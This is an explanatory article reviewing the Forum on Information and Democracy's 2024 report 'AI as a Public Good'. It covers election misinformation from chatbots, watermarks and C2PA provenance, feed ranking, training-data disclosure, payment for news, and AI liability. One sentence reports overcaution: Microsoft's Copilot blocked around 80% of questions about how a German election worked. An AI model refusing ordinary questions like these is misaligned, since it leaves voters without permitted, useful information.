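# "AI as a Public Good": the 2024 report of the Forum on Information and Democracy

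## Who wrote the report and what it means by a public good

*AI as a Public Good* is a policy report by the Forum on Information and Democracy on artificial intelligence and public information. Published on 28 February 2024, it makes more than 200 recommendations, mainly to governments, AI companies and online platforms. It covers the "information space", meaning the media, platforms, search engines and AI systems through which people create, spread and receive information. These AI systems include chatbots and image generators, and older software such as the recommender systems that choose and order posts in a social media feed and the classifiers that flag hate speech. The four chapters discuss how companies build and test AI systems, who is responsible for the harm these systems cause, which incentives might reward ethical conduct, and how states should supervise the industry.

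### The Forum and its working group

Eleven organisations from civil society and academia founded the Forum, including the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders. Christophe Deloire, the group's secretary-general, chaired the Forum when the report appeared. The Forum works alongside the International Partnership for Information and Democracy, a group of states that dates from 2019 and had 52 signatories in February 2024. These states have committed to democratic principles for the information space, and the Forum's job is to turn those principles into detailed proposals. The proposals are not legally binding, even on governments that signed up to the Partnership.

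On 28 September 2023 the Forum launched a working group on AI with 14 members. Its co-chairs were Laura Schertel Mendes, a Brazilian law professor who was also advising her country's Senate on AI regulation, and Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. The other members were mostly academics in law, computing and communication, along with a senior UNESCO official and the founder of an Indian media company. According to the Forum's launch statement, *New report of the Forum* (2024), the 14 members came from 13 countries, and more than 150 experts gave their views. Almost 40 of them gave interviews, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, two Microsoft employees and Cédric O, a former French minister who advises the AI company Mistral. Another 61 took part in workshops that local partner organisations helped to arrange in Benin, Ghana, India and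 elsewhere.

A small team of rapporteurs led by Viviana Padelli, an economist, wrote the report, not the members. The Forum states in a disclaimer that the rapporteurs "did not seek unanimity on every conclusion or recommendation", and the members never formally negotiated or validated the result. It would therefore be a mistake to cite any single proposal as the view of Stray, UNESCO or the Partnership's governments, even though officials from those governments commented on a draft in November 2023.

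Some of the report's preferences can be traced to Reporters Without Borders. The rapporteurs recommend that platforms give more prominence to news outlets certified under the Journalism Trust Initiative, which Reporters Without Borders started. They also recommend that newsrooms use the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism as a model, which the organization launched with 16 partners.

### The argument for democratic control

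The report's central argument is that states must regulate AI because it increasingly shapes what citizens know, and what democracy depends on should be under democratic control. Private companies now set the rules for AI, including which safety and ethical guardrails to adopt, according to the Forum's project page, *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Good*.

The argument depends most on the claim about democratic control, which the rapporteurs defend least. Democracy depends on newspapers too, yet liberal democracies take care to keep the state from controlling them. The rapporteurs' best reply is that they mean something wider than state control. They want companies to give members of the public and elected user representatives seats on their boards or on a supervisory council, and to let those representatives veto decisions that directly affect users, such as how the company uses their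 data. They also want citizens' assemblies to deliberate on AI policy. On this reading, the state's main task is to make companies answer to the public, which is easier to defend than making them answer to ministers.

Whether AI shapes what citizens know is an empirical question. The rapporteurs considered it urgent because about three billion people were due to vote in major elections in 2024, but they conceded that nobody yet knew how generative AI would affect targeted campaigning or how much harm fake versions of candidates would cause.

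The fakes mattered less than many people had feared. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every use of AI in that year's elections collected by the magazine Wired. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Journalists in Venezuela, for instance, had used AI presenters to protect themselves from their own government. They also argued that much of the deceptive material would have been cheap to make without AI. Such a collection depends on what journalists notice, so it probably misses a good deal that circulates in private messages.

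Conversation seems to be more persuasive. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates before the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect measured for video advertisements in earlier campaigns. The chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. However, the participants had agreed to the conversation, and a voter at home can end it at any time.

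Chatbots can also get ordinary questions about voting wrong. In early 2024 the AI Democracy Projects (2024) gathered more than 40 election officials and other experts, who put 26 such questions to five models and judged just over half of the answers inaccurate. Democracy Reporting International tested four chatbots before that year's European Parliament elections and found them fairly even-handed between parties, but none was reliably trustworthy on the electoral process. In a study of German state elections, AlgorithmWatch found clear errors in only about 5–10% of the answers from Microsoft's Copilot, but by then Copilot was blocking around 80% of questions about how the election worked.

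Much larger tests followed before the American midterms of November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good analysed 151,872 answers from seven AI services across 63 contested races in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which relays reporting by the broadcaster NPR, gives the October figures: 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Anthropic's Claude made errors on one in three voting questions, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

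In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, separately tested six leading models on American election procedures and voter access. The models did worse in Spanish than in English, which ISD attributes partly to a shortage of Spanish-language sources. *Innovating for the Public Good* also found a gap between the two languages.

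Some of the fall from "just over half" to 13.9% is surely progress, but the two rates do not measure the same thing, because the 2024 testers used their own questions and reached the models through a purpose-built portal. Neither rate measures what voters went on to believe or do. ISD notes that about a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, while only a small proportion of voters knowingly consult them about politics. The claim that AI shapes what citizens know therefore holds in a modest form for now, and it is stronger for chatbots than for deepfakes. The 2026 results lend more support to the complaint about private rule-setting, because accuracy depended more on which company's product a voter used than on what the voter asked.

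### The risk of censorship

The Forum accepts that a government able to steer AI systems to support democracy can also steer them for its own benefit. The rapporteurs write that states can abuse AI by instructing companies to use it to remove unwanted content.

The rapporteurs' main safeguard is an independent authority to supervise AI. The law should guarantee its independence from government, elected officials and companies, and it should have its own budget and conflict-of-interest rules for staff. Where states regulate AI in elections, the rapporteurs want them to regulate how content reaches people, for example by banning some forms of microtargeting, rather than the content itself. Systems for verifying authors should be optional, protect privacy and not be used for censorship. All of these measures should comply with international human rights law.

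These are sensible protections in a country whose courts and regulators already work. They are weakest where a government appoints loyalists to nominally independent bodies, and a report to 52 states has to account for that. The rapporteurs also loosen their own rule about content. They ask states to develop a shared definition of "harmful content" for companies to use in moderation, and they count some legal speech as harmful. The definition would come from a broad public consultation, which helps, but a ministry could also use that process to draw up a list of speech it dislikes.

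### What "public good" means

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. Street lighting is a standard example. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods because people can use them without paying.

The report's glossary defines dozens of terms, from "A/B testing" to "watermarking", but not "public good". In the foreword, Michael Bąk, the Forum's executive director, writes that "Artificial Intelligence is a public good" and that AI must serve people first of all as citizens. Elsewhere the rapporteurs urge developers to approach AI as a public good and not purely as a source of profit for shareholders. Bąk's statement sounds like a description, but the phrase only fits the rest of the report as a demand, which is how the rapporteurs use it, because the 200 recommendations would be unnecessary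 if AI already served everyone as citizens.

A paid chatbot is not a public good in the economist's sense, because the company can refuse service to anyone who does not pay, and each answer uses computing time that someone else might want at a busy hour. It is not a public good in the Forum's sense either, because the company alone decides how the system behaves.

Some models are openly published. Mistral, for example, released the weights of its model Mixtral (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour) for anyone to download. Copying the file leaves the original intact, and Mistral cannot recall the copies. The file is therefore about as close to the economist's public good as a product can be, although the chips and electricity needed to run it are still ordinary private goods. It still falls short of the Forum's standard, because a private company trained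 the model with no public say over the data or the aims.

Conversely, a publicly run AI system could require a login and exclude people, because the rapporteurs prefer such systems to be open source but allow them to stay closed.

| | Does use leave less for others? | Can the owner shut people out? | Does the public have a say? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid chatbot | Yes, at busy times | Yes | No |
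| Private company's openly published model | Not the file, but the computers that run it | Hardly, once copies circulate | No |
| Closed system run in the public interest | Yes, at busy times | Yes | Yes, if its governance works |

The two meanings are closer if the public good is an electorate with reliable information. Such an electorate benefits every citizen, including those who never pay for news, and no one can be excluded from the benefit. That makes it a public good in the economist's sense, and AI can add to it or damage it. The rapporteurs come close to this argument when they call for public research into areas with little commercial appeal, such as recommender systems that benefit society. They do not develop it, though it would have supported their case better than the slogan does.

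*Public AI*, a white paper published in August 2024, is more exact. It calls for universal access to certain capabilities, ultimate public control over development, and funding that keeps the resulting public goods permanently available. The Forum's phrase doesn't separate these conditions, though a project could meet one and fail another.

### Public alternatives

The meaning of "public good" in the report comes mostly from the proposals in Chapter 3, though the glossary defines a "public alternative to for-profit system" as a system developed and run by one or more organisations acting in the public interest. These could be universities, civil-society groups, independent public authorities or bodies modelled on public broadcasters.

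The Forum wants states to pay for computing power and for training datasets that represent their whole populations. Public-interest bodies could use these to build recommender systems, moderation tools and generative models, with news organisations as likely early users. When governments buy AI for their own use, they should choose public, open-source or ethical systems over opaque proprietary ones whenever possible. The rapporteurs want the same legal duties to apply to every developer and deployer, including those of public systems, as far as is feasible.

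The rapporteurs recommend only that states "consider" public funding for these systems, and they give no budget. Elsewhere they tell states to "mandate" measures.

A few days later, Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024) made a bolder version of the case in *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, proposing a United States federal agency that would build general-purpose models and offer them at reasonable cost. Private companies could still compete, but they would have to match the public system on price, quality and ethics. For scale, the three pointed to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion.

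The two plans differ on who should be in control. Sanders and colleagues admit that an agency of this kind would be vulnerable to political change, and they answer mostly with the hope that its administration "can and must be different". The Forum prefers bodies at arm's length from government. This deals with that danger better but makes funding harder to find, since a university or a charity cannot easily raise sums on that scale.

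### The tax on AI companies

Part of the money would come from a new tax. As with a tax on pollution, the reasoning is that companies should pay for the harm they cause to society, which in the case of AI includes making deception easier. The proceeds would fund public alternatives, teaching people about AI, and civil-society projects.

The tax would fall on organisations that deploy AI, with exemptions for research, education and other uses in the public interest. The amount would depend on an organisation's number of users, its revenue from the system and the system's risk class. A company with a chatbot that has 50 million users and that regulators class as high-risk would pay far more than a company that earns the same amount from transcription software for a few thousand office workers.

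That is the intended result, but the tax is a crude way to achieve it. A pollution tax works because it charges for each tonne emitted, so a factory can cut its bill by emitting less. A charge per user is the same for a chatbot that misinforms people as for one that does not. Better behaviour lowers the tax only if it moves a system into a lower risk class, so the tax changes in large steps. The rapporteurs propose no rate. They want the tax to build on the international agreement for a 15% minimum tax on multinational companies, but they do not explain how a charge based on users would fit with an agreement about profits. Civil-society organisations founded the Forum, and such organisations would receive some of the revenue.

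### Certification on the Fair Trade model

Bąk's own label for the whole programme, in the launch statement, was ["Fair Trade AI"](#). 

The Forum asks civil-society organisations, not governments, to create a certification for AI companies modelled on the Fairtrade mark, which tells shoppers that a producer of coffee or bananas has met certain standards. The organisations would first agree on a set of ethical standards with developers, users, researchers and journalists from many countries. An independent non-profit body would then write the assessment criteria, accredit the agencies that carry out checks, and issue the certificates. Companies would pay a fee and undergo regular audits, with the results listed in a public register, and a company that fell short would lose its certificate. As a first step, the rapporteurs suggest simpler ratings, citing Stanford University's Foundation Model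 Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose.

The comparison with coffee is imperfect. Shoppers see certified and uncertified packets side by side and can easily switch, whereas many people use AI inside a search engine or office program that someone else chose. Government purchasing is a more promising way to encourage certification. The rapporteurs want public buyers to favour certified systems, and public procurement amounts to about 12.9% of GDP in the OECD's mostly rich member countries.

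The rapporteurs first describe the certificate as belonging to a company, but their advice to public buyers refers to certified AI systems. A company can behave well for years and then release a bad model. Unless the certifier checks each major release, a buyer would learn something about the supplier's general conduct but not much about the product.

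## Proposals on watermarks, proof of origin and training data

The Forum on Information and Democracy wants AI companies to mark what their systems produce and platforms to show those marks to users, so that someone watching a video can find out where it came from. It also wants companies to disclose the origin of their training data, partly so that news organisations can find out whether a company has used their work and ask for payment.

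### Four tools with different jobs

"AI as a Public Good" often mentions watermarks, provenance records, labels and detection together, but they work differently. A watermark is embedded in the content itself, for example as invisible changes to an image's pixels that software can read. A provenance record is signed information attached to the file. A label is a notice for the viewer, and it is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. Detection software examines the finished item and estimates whether AI made it, without needing a mark.

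| | What it can show | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watermark | A particular AI system made or altered the item | Skilled attackers can remove or imitate it |
| Provenance record | Who signed the file, which edits the signer declared, and whether the file has changed since | Platforms often strip it, and a signer can lie |
| Label | At a glance, that AI played a part | Anyone can crop it out or add a false one |
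| Detection | How likely it is that AI made an unmarked item | It misses fakes and accuses genuine work |

Suppose a news photographer uses an AI tool to remove a speck of dust from a genuine picture, and the tool adds its watermark. A platform that reads only the watermark may label the picture as AI-made, although the event happened as shown. A provenance record can include a thumbnail of the original and the location of the edit, so viewers can see that the change was trivial. In *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft warn that people can exploit this confusion to discredit real images. Microsoft co-founded the coalition behind the main provenance standard, so its staff have a reason to favour such records, but they are frank about their weaknesses.

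### How a C2PA record works

That standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which has more than 300 members, and the rapporteurs suggest it as a starting point for official rules. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, gives the example of a photograph from a camera that supports the standard. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The camera writes a set of statements about the picture. These must include the actions performed, such as "created", and can include the camera model and a thumbnail.
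2. The camera computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and adds it to the statements. This ties the record to one exact file.
3. The camera lists the statements in a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret key. A certificate from an approved authority shows who holds the key.
4. A time-stamping service confirms that the record existed at a given moment, so the signature can still be checked after the certificate expires. A camera without a connection can get the stamp later, as long as its certificate is still valid.
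5. The camera embeds the record in the image file. If someone edits the picture with compatible software, the software signs a new record and keeps the old one as part of the history.
6. A viewer's software checks the signature, confirms that the certificate comes from an issuer on C2PA's trust list, recomputes the hash and compares the two codes.

A successful check shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the picture is truthful, as C2PA (2025) itself stresses, because a genuine camera can sign a photo of a staged scene.

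The record of an image's origin is most vulnerable when the image is distributed. C2PA acknowledges that social media platforms commonly remove or corrupt the record when they resize or compress an image. A watermark can help by carrying an identification number that leads to a stored copy of the record. If there is no watermark, software can search for the record with a fingerprint, a code computed from the image's general appearance, though a person should review the match.

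However, the full check still fails after the record is recovered, because resizing has changed the file and the hash no longer matches. Young and colleagues worked through 60 possible combinations of results from the record, the watermark and the fingerprint. Only 20 justified high confidence, and all of them required a matching hash. The share of actual files that reach high confidence would be much lower than a third for now, since most files have no record to find.

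### What companies and platforms would have to do

"AI as a Public Good" recommends that states require every AI system to watermark all the synthetic content it generates, including text, and to support reliable ways of detecting that content. Anyone who distributes the content would have to preserve the watermark. Platforms would have to look for provenance information and AI-generated content "by the best means currently available" and show users what they find. States would set the standards through a process that includes civil society and academics. These groups should have a real say, because setting the standards involves deciding which certificate authorities to trust and how much a camera records about its owner.

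The duty to preserve a watermark is too narrow, because a platform that keeps the watermark but shrinks the picture still breaks the provenance record. To keep the chain of records intact, the platform would have to add a signed record of the resizing. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore this.

Watermarks and proof of origin work less well for text. Secure records of origin only work for text inside formats such as PDF or Office documents, and are lost as soon as someone copies the text out. Watermarks are unreliable in short passages, and rewording can destroy them. A watermark would also do little about the chatbots that gave voters wrong information, since their users already know they are talking to a machine. It would matter mainly when someone pastes the text into a post or a fake news site, but that text is often short or rewritten, so the watermark may fail.

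The rapporteurs want AI companies to make their detection techniques public and free. Young and colleagues, however, want extra safeguards before a company opens its watermark detector to everyone, because attackers can also learn from it.

### Carelessness, removal and forgery

The rapporteurs admit that people can remove watermarks and that detection makes mistakes. How much a watermarking mandate can still achieve depends on who is spreading the content, so the report's table of possible attacks is useful because it sorts them by the attacker's intent and skill.

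The report lists user education, provenance and detection as defences for cases where people unknowingly share misleading synthetic images. It omits watermarks here, even though they work best when nobody is trying to remove them. It does include them among the defences against people who mislead on purpose but make no effort to hide it, such as the operators of "content farms" that publish junk in bulk. A watermark mandate would probably help most with these two groups, because platforms could easily identify a lot of material. It would do less for victims of non-consensual intimate images, whom the report places under the same heading. Labelling such an image as AI-made does not undo the harm, although a platform could use the watermark to block the image.

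The rapporteurs propose tamper-resistant watermarks, backed by detection and provenance records, to counter deliberate removal. However, Young and colleagues cite methods published in 2025 that removed watermarks from images and audio almost perfectly with little loss of quality. One of these methods won a contest linked to the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference. They expect attackers with the resources of a state to defeat watermarks, provenance records and fingerprints alike. They also consider it technically infeasible to make marks "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which a California law requires where feasible. The Forum's wording, which refers to the best available means, is more sensible because it lets the duty change with the technology.

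Forged provenance is potentially worse than missing provenance, because a false record makes a fake look authentic. The main remedy is to revoke stolen certificates, which works only after someone has noticed the theft. Version 2.3 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification (2026) lets a certificate reflect how secure the signing device was, so a checker can treat a well-protected cloud service differently from an ordinary phone. Young and colleagues think a conventional offline camera needs secure signing hardware to support high confidence.

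A mandate would also miss people who run a modified model on their own computers. An intact mark is therefore useful evidence that AI played a part, but a missing mark is only weak evidence that it did not. Platforms would need to explain this, or users might take unlabelled fakes for real pictures. It is just as worrying that people may dismiss genuine footage without a provenance record once such records are common.

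This is why Young and colleagues advise tools for the public to show only high-confidence results and to leave weaker signals to investigators. The Forum's proposed duty to display whatever the best available methods detect is broader, and could lead a platform to accuse an honest photographer of using AI because of a weak signal. But a platform that showed only high-confidence results would say nothing about an AI image whose watermark had survived changes to its file. A notice that AI may have been involved seems a reasonable compromise, provided it looks clearly different from a verified result.

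Young and colleagues leave it to later research to determine whether any of these notices changes what people believe. They report that platforms display provenance in vastly different ways, which makes it hard for users to learn what a notice means. In an internal analysis, Microsoft expected each method to do little against some kinds of harm. The case for a labelling mandate therefore rests more on the low cost of marking than on proof that labels protect voters.

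### The "right of recommendability"

"AI as a Public Good" addresses its most drastic idea about provenance to platforms rather than governments. Content and users would both need a "right of recommendability" before a platform promoted them or showed them in feeds. This right would depend on a valid cryptographic signature linked to "trusted entities". The idea is attractive because bots and fake accounts are easy to create, whereas trusted signatures would be harder to obtain in bulk.

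For example, a woman might film police officers beating a protester and post the video from a new account without her name because she fears arrest. Her phone might be too old to sign the video digitally. Under this rule, her genuine video would appear in nobody's feed, and only people with the link would find it. The interior ministry's denial, signed by its press office, could reach millions. If the government also had a say in who counted as a trusted entity, people would in effect need its permission to reach a wide audience.

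The rule is also poorly suited to stopping forgers. "AI as a Public Good" lists withholding recommendations among the defences against forged provenance, but a successful forger already has a signature that passes the check. The platform would hide the witness's video and promote the forgery until someone revoked the certificate.

The rapporteurs' optional system for verifying authors is much gentler. It would use techniques such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let a person prove a fact without revealing the information behind it. The witness could prove that she holds a valid credential without revealing who she is. Platforms would then amplify authenticated work by authors who had chosen to be verified.

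As written, the two proposals conflict, because authentication is hardly optional if an author who declines it disappears from feeds. They can be reconciled if a signature counts in a post's favour but its absence does not keep the post out. Authors would also have to be able to sign without giving their names. This is technically plausible, because *Identity Assertion*, a specification for use with C2PA records, treats a named person's identity as a separate signal from the signature of the device or software. Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media* notes that identifying signers can expose them to retaliation, and Microsoft's cryptographers have released a prototype for more anonymous signing.

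A prototype does not help someone with an old phone, though, and even with a perfect proof, the issuer still has a list of everyone who holds a credential. In a small town, that list might be short enough to be dangerous. A newsroom or human rights group could instead check the footage and sign it in its own name. The International Press Telecommunications Council already keeps a list of verified news publishers that works with C2PA. Signing on the witness's behalf would protect her identity, but it takes time, and she would depend on an organisation being willing to vouch for her. Platforms therefore still need to allow unsigned posts into the feed.

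### Feeds that do not optimise for engagement

Signatures would affect which posts are eligible for a feed, but a recommender system would still rank them. Most of these systems have favoured posts that get engagement, meaning clicks, likes, shares, comments and time spent. The rapporteurs object that extreme or emotional posts tend to attract more engagement whether or not they inform anyone. They want states to require platforms to offer alternatives that rank content by reliability, diversity or "bridging" (approval from people who usually disagree).

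Suppose one post about a pension reform gets 900 likes, nearly all from opponents, and another gets 400, split evenly between opponents and supporters. A feed ranked by likes would show the first post on top, while a bridging feed would show the second. A chronological feed orders posts by time regardless of who liked them, so the rapporteurs do not regard it as a sufficient alternative. EU law already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, but that feed could still rank posts by total likes.

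Letting people choose their feed is worthwhile, but it has limited effect if most keep the default, because those who switch still live among voters who have not. *A Right to Constructive Optimization* (Naudts, Helberger and colleagues, 2025) offers a better foundation for the demand. It argues that people, as democratic citizens and not only as consumers, have a claim on what very large platforms optimise for. The rapporteurs move in this direction when they ask states to hold platforms accountable for reducing the weight of harmful metrics. They also want independent researchers to run experiments on platforms, which would show whether a metric causes the harm.

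Platforms can change their ranking when they want to. The report cites Facebook, which gave mainstream publishers more prominence around the 2020 American election and had reversed the change by mid-December. But giving more weight to "reliable" sources requires someone to decide which sources are reliable, and a bridging feed could bury an accurate story that one side dislikes. Several competing alternatives would be safer than a single approved one.

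### Disclosing the training data

"AI as a Public Good" recommends that states make AI companies publish information about their training datasets, including a searchable database. Companies would have to explain how they obtained and selected the data, whether they had licences for it, and whether it included copyrighted work. They would also have to describe its topics, languages, known biases and processing, and summarise the demographics of the people whose data it contains. Vetted researchers and watchdogs would get direct access to the datasets, and the public would get a simpler account.

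The usefulness of training data disclosure depends on how much detail people can search. If a company says only that some share of its data is news, a local newspaper can't tell whether the company copied its archive. The newspaper needs at least a list of websites, with dates and the amount of text taken from each. Publishing the full text would let people check for any text, but it would also republish private information and the articles whose owners are complaining. A searchable list of sources, with closer inspection for researchers and rights holders, seems the most workable reading of the proposal.

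To produce the demographic summary, a company might have to infer authors' age, ethnicity or religion, because text from the web rarely comes with this information. This would be hard to reconcile with the rapporteurs' demand that companies collect as little personal data as possible.

### Paying news organisations

"AI as a Public Good" proposes that states give media organisations and journalists three rights based on disclosure. The right to know would let them demand information about the use of their work in training and fine-tuning. The right to opt out would cover training, material that a newsroom enters into an AI system, and "grounding", in which a system retrieves current search results and bases its answer on them. The right to fair compensation would apply whenever a company trained a system on media content.

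The rapporteurs offer four ways to arrange payment and do not choose between them:

| Option | Basis for payment | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earmarked tax on AI companies' revenue | The company's income | Can support small outlets | Someone must decide which media deserve money |
| Collective bargaining | A deal between the company and a group of publishers | Small outlets gain bargaining power | The company may prefer to stop using their work |
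| Copyright | Permission for each use | Owners can refuse | Lawsuits are slow and expensive |
| Royalties | Continuing use of the trained model | Income can grow with use | It is hard to link an answer to a particular article |

The copyright option is hard to reconcile with the right to opt out. If using an article without permission and payment is an infringement, the company must ask first and the publisher has no need to opt out. The report also proposes a general presumption that scraping data for training is illegal unless the data is openly published or the developer can show that the use is lawful. An opt-out only makes sense where use is allowed by default, and it favours publishers with the staff to manage it. States would have to decide whether use without permission is allowed or prohibited by default.

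The rapporteurs compare royalties with Spotify's payments to musicians. Spotify can count how often someone plays a song, but a model is trained on millions of documents, and credit for an answer usually cannot be divided among them. With grounding, however, the system retrieves identifiable articles that a company could log and pay for. A royalty for grounding combined with an earmarked tax for training would probably work better than either alone. The tax would need the safeguards the rapporteurs demand, namely independent and transparent allocation that respects editorial independence.

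Payment for grounding has also become more urgent. Zuckerman (2026) writes in *Civic Information Architecture* that the shift from search towards AI has aggravated the problems of journalism's business model. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Background Report AI workstream* (2026) also focuses on the media's visibility and financial viability. A reader who gets the answer from a chatbot may never visit the newspaper that reported the story, and a payment for old training data does not make up for the lost visit. Opting out is a poor remedy for a small newspaper, because the newspaper would then disappear from the chatbot's answers. Its bargaining position depends on whether it and its competitors can refuse together, which is the best argument for letting publishers negotiate as a group.

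## Proposals on liability, individual rights and oversight

The Forum on Information and Democracy also proposes liability rules, rights for people affected by AI, and checks on AI systems before and after release, because watermarks and disclosure can show where a recording or an answer came from but do not compensate anyone it harms.

### Who has to prove what

"AI as a Public Good" recommends fault-based liability for most AI systems, but with the burden of proof reversed. Under ordinary fault-based liability, as the report's glossary defines it, the victim has to prove that the defendant caused the harm deliberately or negligently. Under the proposal, developers, who design or build a system, and deployers, who control its use, would be liable for failures of risk mitigation, transparency or care unless they could prove that they had met these duties.

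The rapporteurs' reason is that a victim often cannot find out who made which mistake, because AI systems are opaque and several companies may contribute to one product. A careful company could still escape liability, so the label "fault-based" is defensible. Poor records might prevent even a careful company from doing so, and the rapporteurs want AI systems to log their own operation automatically.

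| Type of system | Liability | Special rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderation and fact-checking | Fault-based, company proves compliance | Also liable if it offers no workable appeal |
| Recommendation and search ranking | Fault-based, company proves compliance | None |
| Advertising based on online behaviour or context | Fault-based, company proves compliance | None |
| Microtargeting by protected characteristics, such as race or political opinion | Strict: liable even without fault | The rapporteurs also want to ban it |
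| Content generation, chatbots and assistants | Fault-based, company proves compliance | Strict if the company fails to act on a notice of illegal output |

The rapporteurs would exempt moderation systems from strict liability because any such system has to trade off wrongful removals against missed threats. They would also exempt recommender systems, because ranking is subjective and a bad outcome does not prove that the system malfunctioned.

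"AI as a Public Good" proposes both a ban on microtargeting, which lets a regulator punish the company, and strict liability, which lets a victim claim damages if the company breaks the ban. Having both rules is less of a problem than the lack of a definition of microtargeting in the glossary. Because language is among the protected characteristics, an election office that advertised Spanish-language voting information only to Spanish speakers might break the ban.

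The "strict" liability rule for generative AI is narrower than its name suggests, because it applies only after a company has failed to respond promptly to a notice, which is itself a kind of fault. The company could then offer no excuse. The report sets no deadline for responding. It also recommends that the law clarify that AI output is not third-party content, so that chatbot companies could not claim the immunity that some countries give to hosts of users' posts.

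### A cloned voice before an election

Suppose that two days before a Tuesday election, someone uses a commercial tool to clone a candidate's voice and makes a recording in which she appears to tell her supporters that voting has moved to Wednesday. The recording spreads on a social media platform, and a voter believes it and misses the election.

| | What they would have to prove | Does it matter whether the recording is illegal? |
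| --- | --- | --- |
| Voter or candidate | Harm and, on the likeliest reading, that the recording caused it and the company's tool made the recording | Yes, if they sue the platform as host or the tool company over an ignored notice |
| Voice-tool company | That it met its duties on risk, transparency and care | No, unless it ignored a notice; if it did and the recording is illegal, proof of care does not help |
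| Platform | That it took the precautions the law specifies | Yes for hosting the recording, no for recommending it |

The voter's position is weaker than the reversed burden of proof suggests. "AI as a Public Good" proposes that AI companies bear the burden, but does not specify whether this covers causation. Its more specific rule presumes negligence where a generative system has "caused" harm, so the voter would probably still have to show that the recording led to the missed vote and that the tool produced the recording. A surviving watermark would help identify the tool. A court would then have to decide what a lost vote is worth, and the report leaves the definition of harm to later consultation. The candidate can at least complain that someone used her voice without consent, but she would struggle to prove how many votes she lost as a result.

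The company would have to show, for example, that it checked whether speakers had consented to cloning, tested the tool for impersonation of politicians and ran a working complaints channel. If it succeeded, the voter would get nothing from the company. Courts could order the company to disclose documents even before trial, and they would treat anything it withheld as favourable to the voter. This rule may matter more to the voter than the formal burden of proof, because it gives the company a strong reason to hand over its records.

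The platform would be presumed liable for illegal content unless it proved that it had taken a longer list of precautions. It would have to let users report content and appeal against decisions, and work with fact-checkers and trusted flaggers (organisations whose reports it handles through a special channel). It would also have to assess systemic risks, meet transparency rules, and use state-of-the-art detection, labelling and provenance standards.

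Whether the recording is illegal depends on the country. "AI as a Public Good" notes that impersonating someone online is not automatically a crime, though it may amount to identity theft or fraud. It cites laws in California and Washington that prohibited political deepfakes shortly before an election unless a clear notice disclosed them. If the recording is lawful, the presumption against the platform as a host no longer applies. The platform would still be responsible for its recommender system if that system promoted the recording, because the rule for recommender systems does not require the content to be illegal. The person who made the recording would be liable under existing law for harm caused intentionally, provided they could be identified.

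Mozilla (2025) divides designing AI liability into three steps: choosing a regime, sharing liability among the companies involved, and dealing with gaps in information. The Forum's scheme is weakest on sharing liability. If the voice company had built its tool on another firm's model, both firms would in principle be liable, and the rapporteurs want the contract between them to allocate responsibility. But the rapporteurs observe that such contracts tend to favour the model's developer. A small company that buys access to a large firm's model might have to accept most of the risk.

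The scheme also leaves a gap when everyone took the required precautions but the voter was still deceived. *AI Liability Report: The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability with immunity for companies that take measures such as independent audits and disclosure, and with a no-fault fund that pays victims quickly. The Forum's compliance defence resembles the immunity option, except that a company learns only in court whether it has done enough. A no-fault fund would fill the gap, although it is hard to say how much it should pay for a missed vote.

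### The danger to lawful speech

A platform that leaves an illegal post online risks a lawsuit, while one that deletes a lawful post usually risks only annoying a user. *Why there is no due process online* (2019) argues that companies facing liability therefore have a rational bias towards removing too much.

The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Empirical evidence over removal internet companies under intermediary liability laws* (2021) collects studies of notice-and-takedown systems, under which companies remove content after a complaint. In a Dutch experiment from 2004, the group Bits of Freedom posted a famous 19th-century essay that was out of copyright and then sent false copyright complaints. Seven of ten internet providers took it down. Oxford researchers did the same with a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. A British provider removed it without question, but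 an American one first asked for the formal declarations that US law requires, including one under penalty of perjury. The comparison covers only two providers, but it suggests that complaint procedures, as well as liability rules, affect whether companies remove lawful content.

Larger samples give mixed results. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2017), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, found that many American copyright notices were of questionable validity. TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"* reports that share and adds that Google acted on 97.5% of the requests it received. A critic objected in Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* that most of the notices in the sample had gone to Google, so the percentage does not describe takedowns in general. By contrast, an Israeli study on the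 Stanford list found that at least 88% of genuine copyright requests identified clear infringements and only 5% targeted probably lawful uses. However, two-thirds of all requests in that study concerned damage to reputation, not copyright, and most of those came from a single abusive sender. A politician who wants a recording they dislike removed is more likely to resemble that sender than a software company protecting its product.

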